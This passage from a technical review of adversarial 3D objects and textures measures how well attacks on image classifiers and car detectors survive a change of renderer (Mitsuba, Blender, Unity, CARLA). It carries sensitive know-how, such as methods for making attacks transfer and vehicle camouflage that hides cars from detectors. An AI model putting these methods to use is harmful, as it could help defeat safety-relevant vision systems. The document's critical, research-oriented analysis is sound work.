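They then rendered the same meshes in an older version of Mitsuba, which provides no gradients but can add the cast shadows and reflected light that the Neural Mesh Renderer leaves out.

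The targeted attack barely transferred. The untargeted results were much better, with average success of 59.8% for DenseNet and 60.9% for Inception-v3:

| Target class during optimization | DenseNet, any wrong label in Mitsuba | Inception-v3, any wrong label in Mitsuba |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 65.2% | 67.1% |
| Bicycle | 69.1% | 83.3% |
| Boat | 66.7% | 39.6% |
| Bottle | 63.0% | 76.9% |
| Chair | 37.1% | 32.1% |
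| Dining table | 70.3% | 75.0% |
| Sofa | 47.9% | 52.3% |
| Average | 59.8% | 60.9% |

Each row is named for the attacker's target label, not the object's true class. In the "chair" row, the attacker had tried to turn airplanes, bicycles and other objects into chairs, and DenseNet gave 37.1% of these meshes a wrong label in Mitsuba, whether "chair" or another. The near-100% score in the Neural Mesh Renderer counts only meshes that got the intended label. Since those meshes are also mislabeled, untargeted success there was at least as high, and the retained share for untargeted attacks is about 0.6.

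The precision of each figure depends on the number of meshes behind it, and the two versions of the paper differ on this. The published version has 72 camera and light settings for each class, while the earlier *Realistic Adversarial Examples in 3D Meshes* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) has 72 samples in total. With 72 in total, each row would be based on roughly 60 images and have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Even then, the gap between "chair" and "bicycle" is far too large to be noise.

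### Were the unaltered meshes still recognizable?

An untargeted score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the classifiers recognized the original meshes in Mitsuba. According to the supplement, Yang and colleagues rendered the original meshes in the Neural Mesh Renderer, which they used for optimization, and discarded every view that either classifier got wrong. Accuracy on the remaining views was therefore 100% in that renderer, but they report no equivalent check in Mitsuba for this test.

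Some of the selected views must have passed narrowly, and a different renderer can cause these to be misclassified without any attack. Accuracy on unaltered meshes in Mitsuba can therefore only be equal to or lower than in the renderer used for selection. If it was 80%, the attack lowered accuracy in Mitsuba by 40 points rather than 60, and the retained share would be 0.4.

The spread in the table roughly limits how much of the error the change of renderer can explain. If the attack had done nothing in Mitsuba and the change of renderer had caused all the errors, the target class would be irrelevant. Rows would then differ only because each leaves out the objects that already belong to its target class. If the seven classes are about equally common, two rows could differ by at most one sixth, or 17 points. The actual range is 33 points for DenseNet and 51 for Inception-v3, so the deformations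 must have mattered.

The lowest row also suggests a limit on the renderer's effect. A mesh that Inception-v3 fails to recognize in its original shape will usually remain unrecognized after being deformed toward a chair. If so, the 32.1% in that row already includes nearly all the errors on unaltered meshes from the other six classes. The renderer alone would then explain at most about a third of cases there, and the attack would still have a real effect on the average. This is an inference from the published percentages, and one extra run with the unaltered meshes would measure the renderer's effect directly.

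### Why targeted attacks lose more

An adversarial object that loses its target label in a new renderer still counts as an untargeted success if the classifier mislabels it. Suppose an airplane mesh has the target label "bicycle", and in the optimization renderer the classifier scores "bicycle" at 6.0, "airplane" at 5.2 and "boat" at 5.0. A new renderer then moves each score up or down by 1, independently and with equal chance. Of the eight possible outcomes, "bicycle" comes first in five, "airplane" in two and "boat" in one. The targeted success rate is therefore 5/8 and the untargeted rate is 6/8.

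With ten classes at 5.0 instead of one, "bicycle" wins only about half the time, because whenever its own score drops, one of the ten has almost certainly risen past it. Untargeted success stays at about 75%. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so there are many candidates to overtake the target. (The numbers are invented, and real changes in score would not be independent.)

Errors on unaltered meshes widen the gap further, because they inflate untargeted scores far more than targeted ones.

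Xiao and colleagues probably left little room for such shifts when they made the meshes. They set $\lambda$, the weight of the smoothness penalty, by a five-round binary search. Such a search is normally used to find the gentlest change that still works, which tends to leave the target scoring only slightly higher than the alternatives. They also optimized each of these meshes for one camera and one light, without EOT's averaging.

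Targeted shape attacks can fail when the camera angle changes, even if the renderer stays the same. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues optimized shapes for several camera angles at once and tested them on 20 unseen angles from the same range, all in the Neural Mesh Renderer. With 15 training views, targeted success was 79% over a range of 15 degrees, 74% over 35 degrees and 48% over 60 degrees. With only 5 training views, it was 67%, 45% and 28% respectively. They did not re-render these meshes in Mitsuba, so it remains unclear whether optimizing for several camera angles also protects against a change of renderer.

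Shape attacks also depend heavily on the renderer's lighting model. Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements on strongly curved parts close to the camera, such as edges, where a small movement changes the surface direction most. A renderer that adds a shadow or reflected light at such an edge changes the shading that the optimizer had tuned.

### Matching an unknown camera and light

In the controlled test, the attacker knew the camera and light exactly. Xiao and colleagues also proposed a procedure for scenes where both are unknown. The attacker needs the object's mesh $S$, a photorealistic image $I'$ of the unaltered object in the scene, the object's outline $M$ in that image, and full access to the classifier or detector, but treats the renderer as a black box.

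The attacker begins with the camera. The differentiable renderer draws the silhouette of the mesh from a trial position $P$, and gradient descent adjusts the position until the silhouette fits:

$$\hat P = \arg\min_P \|R_{\text{mask}}(S;P) - M\|^2 .$$

Light doesn't affect a silhouette, so this step can ignore it. With the camera estimate fixed, the attacker adjusts the lights in the differentiable renderer until the object's pixels resemble those in the photorealistic image:

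$$\hat L = \arg\min_L \|M\circ\big(R(S;\hat P,L) - I'\big)\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\circ$ restricts the comparison to pixels on the object. Xiao and colleagues used five directional lights and an ambient light. These can't reproduce the scene exactly, because real shadows and reflected light vary from place to place, while the Neural Mesh Renderer applies the same lights everywhere. Fitting the lights before the attack removes part of the difference between the renderers.

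The attacker then runs the attack in the differentiable renderer, making small random changes to the estimated camera and lights at each step. Yang and colleagues also varied the object's position and continued until the attack succeeded with high confidence. Finally, the attacker puts the altered mesh back into the original scene, renders it in Mitsuba and runs the classifier on the resulting image.

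The published evidence for this procedure consists of two examples. The first is an airplane under an outdoor sky, rendered in Mitsuba. The classifier labeled the unaltered mesh "airliner" and the altered mesh "hammerhead", the shark the attacker had chosen as the target. The second is the Stanford bunny, a standard test mesh, in an indoor scene. The altered bunny caused the detector YOLO-v3 to miss a chair at the left of the picture.

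Both examples include a Mitsuba render of the unaltered object, which the larger test lacks, so the renderer alone doesn't explain the errors. They show that a targeted shape attack can still work in Mitsuba, but Xiao and colleagues give no success rate, so it isn't clear how often it does. It is also unclear which part of the procedure helped, because the attacker made three changes from the controlled test at once: fitting the light, adding random variation and aiming for high confidence.

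### Textured objects in MeshLab and Blender

*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents TT3D, a later attack that kept its target label far more reliably. TT3D changes mainly an object's colors. It first fits a neural radiance field to photographs of the object. The field gives a color and a density for any point in space, and TT3D extracts from it a mesh with a color at each vertex.

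In TT3D, Huang and colleagues optimize a 3D grid of stored features and a small neural network that turns the features into vertex colors, rather than optimizing the colors directly. Neighboring vertices draw on the same part of the grid, so their colors tend to change together and the result looks less like random noise. TT3D also moves the vertices slightly. During optimization, nvdiffrast renders the object from random viewpoints and distances, and the attack varies the contrast and blur of the images.

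They applied this to 100 objects, with random ImageNet labels as targets, and made one set of adversarial objects against ResNet-101 and another against DenseNet-121. For the standard test, they rendered each object from 100 random views with nvdiffrast and scored the images on eleven classifiers. They then repeated the scoring with images from MeshLab and Blender. All figures below are targeted ASRs in percent, with the classifier used for optimization in bold.

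| Classifier that scored the images | ResNet-101 objects: nvdiffrast | MeshLab | Blender | DenseNet-121 objects: nvdiffrast | MeshLab | Blender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.85 | 53.89 | 60.03 | 70.98 | 46.34 | 47.66 |
| ResNet-101 | **88.98** | **60.74** | **83.88** | 51.61 | 40.33 | 39.06 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.96 | 50.18 | 51.15 | 59.59 | 39.43 | 30.94 |
| VGG-16 | 58.29 | 45.43 | 39.47 | 57.59 | 43.24 | 42.34 |
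| VGG-19 | 51.54 | 40.00 | 40.29 | 50.25 | 38.00 | 40.00 |
| Inception-v3 | 55.14 | 43.33 | 49.34 | 43.81 | 34.00 | 31.25 |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.14 | 51.20 | 60.17 | **96.74** | **74.67** | **88.75** |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.71 | 56.56 | 36.68 | 40.59 | 43.04 | 29.84 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 57.69 | 45.50 | 43.59 | 45.06 | 29.43 | 26.09 |
| Swin-B | 69.80 | 54.65 | 50.00 | 55.15 | 44.85 | 39.53 |
| ViT-B/16 | 55.84 | 45.80 | 48.19 | 36.49 | 33.75 | 26.09 |

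Of the 44 MeshLab and Blender scores in the table, 43 are lower than the corresponding nvdiffrast score, so the table doesn't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that there is "no significant performance degradation" across renderers. The only increase is for the DenseNet-121 objects on EfficientNet-B0 in MeshLab, from 40.59% to 43.04%. The largest drop is for the ResNet-101 objects on DenseNet-121 in MeshLab, from 89.14% to 51.20%.

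Their claim that the objects still perform well is better supported. A classifier that guessed at random would pick the target label for 0.1% of images, and the lowest score in the table is 26.09%. The missing baseline makes the untargeted Mitsuba results harder to interpret, but it is a much smaller problem here because these attacks are targeted.

On the classifier used for optimization (scores in bold), Blender lowered the ASR by 5 points for the ResNet-101 objects and 8 for the DenseNet-121 objects, compared with 28 and 22 in MeshLab. On the other ten classifiers, Blender lowered the average ASR by 16 to 18 points, slightly more than MeshLab did. The average for the ResNet-101 objects fell from 65.4% in nvdiffrast to 48.7% in MeshLab and 47.9% in Blender, and the average for the DenseNet-121 objects fell from 51.1% to 39.2% and 35.3%.

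A likely reason is that the optimizer raises the target class's score well above the others on its own classifier, so the target can still rank first when a new renderer changes the image. On another classifier, the target class often leads only narrowly or depends on a detail that the new renderer blurs. Whatever the cause, a test that changes only the renderer can miss drops in attack success that appear when the classifier changes too, and an attacker who doesn't know the victim's classifier faces both changes.

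MeshLab's results also suggest that realism is not the only factor. MeshLab is mainly a program for inspecting and repairing meshes, and Xiao and colleagues, for instance, used it to add triangles to their models. Blender can produce photorealistic images, yet the attack did better there than in MeshLab on the classifier used for optimization. An attack can fail even in a renderer simpler than a game engine if the images differ from those used in optimization in ways that affect the attack.

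### What remains unclear in the TT3D test

Huang and colleagues don't report the lights, the cameras or the number of images for MeshLab and Blender, or how they imported the colors. For 3D printing, they converted the vertex colors into a texture image with a UV map. If they did something similar for Blender, the conversion could have altered the pattern slightly. So the losses in MeshLab and Blender may not come from the renderers alone, whereas those in the Mitsuba test do, because it used plain objects and fixed settings.

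The Blender test seems to have used fewer images than the standard test, which had 100 images of each of 100 objects, or 10,000 in all. All eleven Blender scores for the DenseNet-121 objects correspond to a whole number of images out of 640 (88.75% is 568 of 640, and 26.09% is 167 of 640). A random percentage with two decimals has only about a 6% chance of doing so, which makes it very unlikely that all eleven fit by chance. For the ResNet-101 objects, nine of the eleven scores fit a total of 608.

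If these images covered only some of the 100 objects, Huang and colleagues' choice of objects could explain part of the difference between the columns. The 5-point loss in Blender might then be due to chance. The average losses of 16 to 18 points on other classifiers are harder to attribute to chance, although those classifiers probably scored the same images, so their results aren't ten independent tests.

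Huang and colleagues also 3D-printed ten objects from each set and filmed them from all sides except below, in front of three backgrounds. Against the classifier used for optimization, the ASR was 76.45% to 91.55% for the ResNet-101 objects and 79.30% to 84.50% for the DenseNet-121 objects. Surprisingly, all six scores are above the corresponding MeshLab score. An object that does poorly in one renderer may therefore still fool a classifier when filmed, though twenty objects are a small sample and the camera angles differed from those in the digital tests.

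The contrast with MeshAdv, whose targeted attacks barely survived in Mitsuba, may not be due to TT3D's method alone, because TT3D also changes color instead of mainly shape, averages over many views, and permits more visible changes. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, its objects scored 0.90 against the clean ones, compared with 0.98 for the unattacked reconstructions. Huang and colleagues also made more and less conspicuous versions. In nvdiffrast, the conspicuous ones mostly scored above 80%, and the subtle ones scored at least 30%. They don't report results for either version in MeshLab or Blender, so it is unclear from this work whether bolder patterns survive a change of renderer better.

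Huang and colleagues built a baseline that could have isolated the effect of TT3D's method. It extends MeshAdv by optimizing the vertex colors and positions directly, with no limit on the change in color. In nvdiffrast, it had a higher success rate than TT3D on the classifier used for optimization, with 99.90% for ResNet-101 and 99.12% for DenseNet-121. Its success rate on the other classifiers never exceeded 9%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Such an attack may well overfit to one renderer too, but they tested the baseline only in nvdiffrast. Testing the finished meshes in Blender would have required no further optimization.

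## Textures made in PyTorch3D and tested in Unity

Meloni and colleagues tested adversarial textures in a game engine, which Mitsuba, MeshLab and Blender are not. They optimized the textures in PyTorch3D and rendered the finished objects in Unity from the same camera positions. They also measured how often the classifiers recognized the unaltered objects in each program, which Xiao and colleagues did not report for their Mitsuba test.

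This work focused on virtual environments, the simulated rooms and streets in which researchers train and test AI systems. Some of these are open projects that take 3D objects from outside contributors, and one altered object affects every scene that includes it. A contributor can render objects in such an environment but can't get gradients from it, so PyTorch3D has to stand in for Unity during optimization.

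### From Unity to PyTorch3D and back

The test objects came from SAILenv, an environment that the Siena Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built on Unity. According to *SAILenv* (2020), a few lines of Python can retrieve images from it, so a classifier can run directly on Unity's output. Meloni and colleagues chose ten household objects that belong to ImageNet classes, including a candle, a floor lamp, a tennis racket and a toilet.

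Unity stores objects as FBX files and PyTorch3D stores them as OBJ files, so Meloni and colleagues wrote a Blender-based script to convert each object for PyTorch3D. They used a Unity plugin to convert the attacked version back.

The materials were harder to match. PyTorch3D expects a single diffuse map, which artists often paint or precompute to include much of the object's final look, while Unity's albedo map holds only the plain surface color. Meloni and colleagues used the albedo map as the diffuse map. They note that this approximation works best in neutral light and on surfaces that reflect little. On a shiny object, the optimizer therefore works on an image without the reflections that Unity will add.

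They don't say whether the unaltered objects went through the same conversion before the baseline measurement in Unity. If those objects kept their original files, any damage from the conversion would count as part of the attack's effect.

### The attack

The camera circled each object at a fixed distance, chosen so that the object filled most of the picture, and took 60 views at varying heights. One directional light shone from the front at an elevation of 75 degrees. The background was plain white or black, whichever gave the higher accuracy on the unaltered object.

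Meloni and colleagues also chose the range of camera heights by hand for each object. Meloni's doctoral thesis, *Learning from Video Streams* (2023), describes the experiment in more detail and explains this choice by mapping Inception-v3's confidence over all angles. The classifier did poorly on the candle and the remote control from below, and on the table from high above. The researchers left out such views because little can be learned about an attack when the classifier already fails on the object.

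The attack itself was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the texture $T$ in small steps of fixed size:

$$T^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(T^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_T L\big)\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's error on the true class, averaged over the views, which the attack increases. The step $\alpha$ was 0.01, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings every color value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Meloni and colleagues tried $\varepsilon$ values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.50. On a color scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ allows a change of about 25 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

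The attack is untargeted in the usual sense, although Meloni calls it targeted in the thesis. The attacked models were two ImageNet classifiers, Inception-v3 and the smaller MobileNetV2.

They scored each object by its accuracy drop:

$$A_{\text{drop}} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a classifier recognizes an object in 48 of 60 views before the attack and in 12 afterward, the drop is 0.75. The drop is close to an ASR over the views the classifier originally got right, except that it can be negative, because the new texture may help the classifier in views it used to get wrong.

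### Results in the two renderers

In PyTorch3D the attack almost always worked. In Unity it kept about two thirds of its effect on MobileNetV2 and two fifths on Inception-v3:

| Limit $\varepsilon$ | MobileNetV2, PyTorch3D | MobileNetV2, Unity | Retained share | Inception-v3, PyTorch3D | Inception-v3, Unity | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
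| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Meloni and colleagues were surprised that so much of the attacks' effect survived, given how different the two programs' images look. But their experiment was a fairly mild test of transfer to a game engine. The objects stood alone under one light, so nothing else in the scene could cast a shadow or reflect colored light onto them. Most of the drop in effect probably comes from the way Unity renders the object's material and processes the image.

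The averages hide a wide spread. These are the accuracy drops for each object at a limit of 0.10:

| Object | MobileNetV2, PyTorch3D | MobileNetV2, Unity | Inception-v3, PyTorch3D | Inception-v3, Unity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Teapot | n.a. | n.a. | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Floor lamp | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| Paper tissue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Plunger | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
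| Pot | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Remote control | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Living room table | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Tennis racket | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Toilet | 1.00 | n.a. | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(The published table identifies the objects only by small pictures. The names here follow the order of the list in Meloni's thesis, which fits every remark in the text about a particular object.)

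The paper tissue's adversarial texture was no less effective against MobileNetV2 in Unity than in PyTorch3D. The same was true of the toilet's texture against Inception-v3. At the other extreme, the floor lamp's texture fooled Inception-v3 in nearly every PyTorch3D view but made the lamp slightly easier to recognize in Unity.

An object's material or shape alone can't explain these differences, because the same object often did well against one classifier and badly against the other. The table lost all its effect against MobileNetV2 but kept about half against Inception-v3, while the racket kept 90% against MobileNetV2 and had no effect on Inception-v3. Across the eight objects with a Unity score for both classifiers, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1. The attack computes a separate texture for each classifier, so the pattern seems to matter at least as much as the object.

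### Excluded objects and missing baselines

"N.a." marks objects that MobileNetV2 did not recognize even with their normal texture. It failed on the teapot in both PyTorch3D and Unity, but on the toilet only in Unity. For the toilet, changing the renderer caused the failure without any attack, so Meloni and colleagues were right to leave the object out.

The exclusions distort the comparison between the classifiers. MobileNetV2's Unity average covers eight objects, while Inception-v3's also includes the teapot and the toilet, the two objects on which the attack against Inception-v3 did best. On the eight shared objects, the mean drop for Inception-v3 in Unity is 0.25 instead of 0.38, and its retained share is 0.27 instead of 0.41. MobileNetV2's retained share stays near 0.64 when the toilet is also removed from its PyTorch3D average.

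Ten objects are also a small sample. The standard error of each Unity average is about 0.11, so another ten household objects could easily give a mean drop of 0.2 or 0.6 for Inception-v3. More views of the same objects would not reduce this error much, because most of the variation is between objects.

Meloni and colleagues don't list the accuracy on unaltered objects, although their formula uses it. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the floor lamp's drop of −0.15 means that Inception-v3 recognized the unaltered lamp in at most 87% of the Unity views, or 52 of 60. If unaltered accuracy is generally lower in Unity, the retained shares above are slightly too high when the effect is counted in percentage points. For example, if it were 95% for every object in PyTorch3D and 85% in Unity, the average drops for Inception-v3 would be 88 and 32 points, a retained share of 0.37.

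Meloni and colleagues also report no random-texture baseline. A fair one would change each texel by a random amount within the same limit as the attack and send the object through the same file conversion. Without it, we can't rule out that any disturbance of the texture would cause part of the drop in Unity. This matters more for MobileNetV2, which they describe as the less robust of the two classifiers. Its larger drop in Unity may mean that the optimized patterns remain more effective against it there, or that almost any change to the surface makes it misclassify the object. They published their code and 3D models, so someone could still run this control.

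The PyTorch3D scores have their own weakness because, according to the thesis, the attack optimized each texture on all the object's views and accuracy was then measured on those same views. The Unity tests also used these views, so a change of viewpoint can't explain the loss there. But a texture fitted to 60 exact pictures may depend on details that a slightly different camera would also destroy. Testing the textures on new PyTorch3D views would show how much of the apparent renderer effect is ordinary overfitting.

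### Why a larger limit barely helped

Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.50 let each color value change by up to five times as much, yet the average drop in Unity only rose from 0.63 to 0.64 for MobileNetV2 and stayed at 0.38 for Inception-v3. This may suggest that stronger patterns don't transfer any better and that the attack fails in Unity because it has learned the wrong pattern.

The experiment can't establish that, because the attack may not have made larger changes when the limit was raised. Meloni explains that the loss leaves out every view that the classifier already gets wrong. A misclassified PyTorch3D view therefore adds nothing to the gradient, even if the true class scores only slightly lower than the predicted one. When the classifier gets all 60 views wrong, the gradient is zero and the texture stops changing. For most objects the attack had reached or nearly reached that point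 at a limit of 0.05, so the textures made under the higher limits could be almost the same as those made under the lowest.

The stopping rule could explain some of the drop in attack success in Unity. It leaves the classifier's mistakes so fragile that a small change in the image can correct them. Xiao and colleagues probably created a similar fragility by searching for the gentlest shape change that fooled the classifier. An attacker could test the stopping rule's effect by optimizing until the wrong class leads by a wide margin and then rendering the result in Unity.

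The tennis racket is the only object for which the attack clearly needed the larger limit. As the limit increased, its drop against Inception-v3 rose from 0.05 to 0.45 and then to 0.97 in PyTorch3D, but was 0.00, 0.00 and 0.07 in Unity. The additional change to the texture was therefore effective in PyTorch3D and almost useless in Unity. This supports the idea of a wrong pattern, but the evidence comes from one object and one classifier.

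### Choosing texels with Unity's images

Meloni and colleagues also used Unity during the attack, without gradients from it. They aimed to alter less of the texture, so that a maintainer checking a contributed object would be less likely to notice anything.

PGD tends to alter far more texels than necessary because it uses only the sign of the gradient. A texel with almost no influence on the classifier changes by the same 0.01 per step as the most important one. A small $\varepsilon$ makes the changes fainter but doesn't reduce the number of texels that change.

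The method first renders the unaltered object in Unity and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to each pixel. This requires differentiating through the classifier but not the renderer. The method then scales the gradient magnitudes to between 0 and 1 and keeps only the pixels above a threshold $\tau_S$. The result is a saliency map, a binary mask that marks where the classifier is sensitive in the Unity render.

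With the same camera position, the object occupies roughly the same pixels in PyTorch3D as in Unity. During the attack, PyTorch3D passes gradients back to the texture only through pixels inside the mask. For example, a pixel with a scaled gradient of 0.15 can influence the texture at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.20. Each of the 60 views has its own mask, so a texel stays unchanged only if no mask lets a gradient reach it.

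Meloni and colleagues compared thresholds of 0.05 and 0.20 with the attack without a mask. They plotted the accuracy drop against the share of altered texels:

| Setting | Typical effect on the classifier | Typical altered area |
|---|---|---|
| No saliency map | High | Large |
| Threshold 0.05 | Intermediate | Fairly small |
| Threshold 0.20 | Low | Smallest |

These are general tendencies in a scatter of points, and the paper reports no averages for the three settings. Its printed formula for the altered share also doesn't match the description. The formula divides the summed size of all color changes by the number of color values, which gives the average change rather than the proportion of texels that changed, but the discussion treats the result as a proportion.

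Meloni adds that the mask usually weakened the attack less in Unity than in PyTorch3D. This would make sense if the mask mostly removes changes that help the attack only in PyTorch3D's images. A simpler explanation may be that the attack was already much weaker in Unity, so it had less effect to lose.

The method doesn't eliminate the differences between the renderers. Unity's images determine where the texture may change, but the direction of each color change still comes from PyTorch3D. If a highlight in Unity reverses the effect of darkening a certain texel, the mask can mark that texel as important while the optimizer keeps darkening it. The map also comes from the unaltered object, so it doesn't track shifts in the classifier's attention as the texture changes. For future work, Meloni suggests fine-tuning the finished object in the target renderer with a gradient-free search method.

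### Later tests

Both classifiers were several years old in 2021, so the results are weak evidence of how newer image classifiers or object detectors would respond to the same textures in Unity.

The survey by Hull and colleagues says that two works, the Unity experiment of Meloni and colleagues and a 2019 paper by Zeng and colleagues, made their objects with PyTorch3D and tested them in Unity and Blender. That can't be right for the 2019 paper, which came out before PyTorch3D, so it doesn't count as a second measurement of transfer from PyTorch3D to another renderer.

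A direct replication with other published textures takes extra work because, as Phute and colleagues point out, a texture made with one method's renderer and UV map can't be evaluated in another framework until somebody rebuilds the connection by hand. They also describe Unreal Engine as the basis of many simulators, including CARLA, which helps explain why much of the later work on vehicles uses Unreal instead of Unity.

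The same mismatch arises in *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026), which presents defensive textures for objects in video games. They are meant to mislead aimbots, cheating programs that find opponents in the game's picture and aim automatically. The textures are made with a version of EOT called Expectation over Renderings. Despite its name, this method uses only one differentiable renderer, which is not the one in the game.

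*Tex3D* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Like Meloni and colleagues, it uses separate programs for the gradients (nvdiffrast) and the test scene (the physics simulator MuJoCo), but it runs them side by side throughout the optimization. At every step, MuJoCo passes the object's position, the camera and the lighting to nvdiffrast, and the updated texture goes back onto the object in MuJoCo. This keeps the geometry and light settings aligned, but the gradients are still computed from nvdiffrast's rendering of the object.

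*Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) uses more realistic shading during optimization. A physically based renderer draws a car with its original paint as a reference for realistic shading, and a differentiable renderer draws the same car with the adversarial texture. Meloni and colleagues had no such reference in their optimization loop, where Unity supplied only the mask.

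## Vehicle camouflage made with mesh renderers and tested in CARLA

Meloni and colleagues tested isolated household objects under one light, whereas cars appear in streets, among shadows and reflections. Many attacks on car detectors use street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. Two well-known attacks, DAS and FCA, use CARLA only for the street and paste in a car rendered with the Neural Mesh Renderer.

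Other researchers later put both textures on a car inside CARLA, where the engine draws everything, and found much smaller effects than the original papers report. But all of these researchers had competing attacks of their own, and their tests changed other things besides the renderer. The clearest evidence about the renderer comes from a 2024 experiment in which one group optimized textures with and without a network that imitates CARLA's lighting, then tested them all against the same detector.

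### The images behind the original scores

DAS (Dual Attention Suppression, 2021) comes from a different group than FCA. Its texture covers only the hood, doors and roof, and is meant to draw a model's attention away from the car without standing out to people. According to Wang and colleagues, who made FCA, DAS adds the pixel values of the rendered car to a CARLA image that still contains the original car. FCA replaces the original car.

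Both methods leave visible errors. *DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows a DAS picture with an opaque windshield and no shadows at the top and bottom of the car. The car and the street come from separate programs, so neither can cast a shadow on the other.

Wang and colleagues scored FCA on 3,000 test images. They don't say outright whether these images were composites, but they must have been. The images came from the DAS dataset, so they predate the FCA texture, and pasting is the only step in the method that can put a new texture on the car. The paper doesn't describe importing the finished texture into CARLA.

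The scores below are P@0.5 in percent:

| Texture | YOLO-V5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.07 | 86.04 | 81.54 | 89.24 |
| DAS | 72.58 | 62.11 | 68.81 | 70.21 |
| DAS extended to the whole car | 60.52 | 51.43 | 49.93 | 52.07 |
| FCA | 32.07 | 34.00 | 28.67 | 30.80 |

Wang and colleagues copied the first two rows from the DAS paper and produced the other two themselves. None of the four detectors was used to optimize the FCA texture, but the renderer was. FCA's lead comes partly from covering the whole car. Extending DAS to the whole car lowers its average score by 15 points, which closes part of the 37-point gap between DAS and FCA.

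It is unclear which images the normal row uses. If it uses the original CARLA images, the engine rendered the normal car and the Neural Mesh Renderer rendered the painted one. Some of the 60-point drop on YOLO-V5 would then be due to the cruder rendering, and a car with ordinary paint might also score lower in a composite. The table has no random-texture row, which could have been used to check this.

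Wang and colleagues also report an ASR of 87.67% for FCA on YOLO-V5 in their tests of different loss functions. This figure can't be based on both the same images and the same definition of a correct detection as the table. In the table, YOLO-V5 finds 92.07% of normal cars and 32.07% of painted cars, so the ASR is at most 74%, even if it found every camouflaged car it had missed with normal paint.

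### The same textures drawn inside CARLA

Two research groups have redrawn these textures in CARLA. The first, Suryanto and colleagues, developed DTA, an attack that uses a renderer trained to imitate the engine. In their paper, they show cars with normal paint, DAS, a random texture and the DTA pattern in a CARLA scene, and only the car with the DTA pattern escapes detection.

*ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a successor to DTA, tested the DAS, FCA and DTA textures against YOLOv3 in both their original pipelines and CARLA. In its lead example, an FCA car goes undetected in its original picture but is detected normally when Unreal Engine 4 renders all of it. One example doesn't establish how often this happens.

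The second group is at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *RAUCA*, report the most detailed numbers, with both a normal and a random texture for comparison. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *CNCA*, repeated most of that test for an attack that aims at more natural-looking patterns. All three papers used the Audi E-Tron, the car for which the DAS and FCA textures were made:

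| Paper | Textures used as published | Older attacks optimized again | Views of the car in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTIVE | DAS, FCA | CAMOU, DTA | 50 locations, 5 to 15 m away, camera pitch 0 to 45° |
| RAUCA | DAS, FCA, DTA, ACTIVE | None | 4 locations per weather, 5 to 20 m away, camera elevation 0 to 67.5°, 16 weathers |
| CNCA | DAS, FCA, DTA, ACTIVE | None | 8,192 images in 16 weathers |

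Reusing a published texture tests the same texture that produced the original score. Optimizing it again can make it stronger or weaker. For example, *ACTIVE* optimized its version of the DTA pattern with its own renderer instead of DTA's, according to its supplement.

Zhou and colleagues combined four sun heights, including one far below the horizon, with four fog densities to make their 16 weather conditions. A second set has 16 other conditions, including a rainy night and a dust storm. They tested each texture on 7,593 images per set with six detectors. The values below are average precision, averaged over the six detectors. Lyu and colleagues used the same detectors, except for YOLOF in place of YOLOX.

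| Texture | RAUCA test, 16 weathers | RAUCA test, 16 other weathers | CNCA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.785 | 0.831 | 0.779 |
| Random | 0.666 | 0.704 | 0.678 |
| DAS | 0.725 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| FCA | 0.639 | 0.641 | 0.650 |
| DTA | 0.521 | 0.554 | 0.541 |
| ACTIVE | 0.487 | 0.517 | 0.504 |
| RAUCA | 0.407 | 0.403 | |
| CNCA | | | 0.495 |

In the first test, FCA lowers average precision by 0.146, but a random texture lowers it by 0.119. Most of FCA's effect in CARLA may therefore come from the car's unusual appearance rather than from the optimization. DAS is less effective than the random texture on every detector, though the comparison puts DAS at a disadvantage because it leaves much of the car's normal paint visible.

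FCA keeps a clearer advantage on YOLOv3, the detector it was optimized against. It scores 0.555 there, compared with 0.623 for the random texture, and the gap is wider in the other weathers (0.634 against 0.752). On the other five detectors in the first test, it leads the random texture by an average of only 0.02. TT3D showed a similar pattern in Blender.

The CNCA column closely matches the first, but it isn't independent confirmation because the two papers have the same authors and use the same car, camera positions and weather conditions. Both also give 59,152 as the number of images used to test their renderers, although the factors in RAUCA's appendix multiply to 49,152.

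Faster R-CNN is the only detector that appears both in FCA's original table and in the Harbin group's tests. This makes a rough comparison possible:

| Test | Normal | Random | DAS | FCA | Retained share, DAS | Retained share, FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composites, P@0.5 | 86.0 | | 62.1 | 34.0 | | |
| CARLA, RAUCA test | 76.1 | 65.2 | 71.0 | 65.4 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
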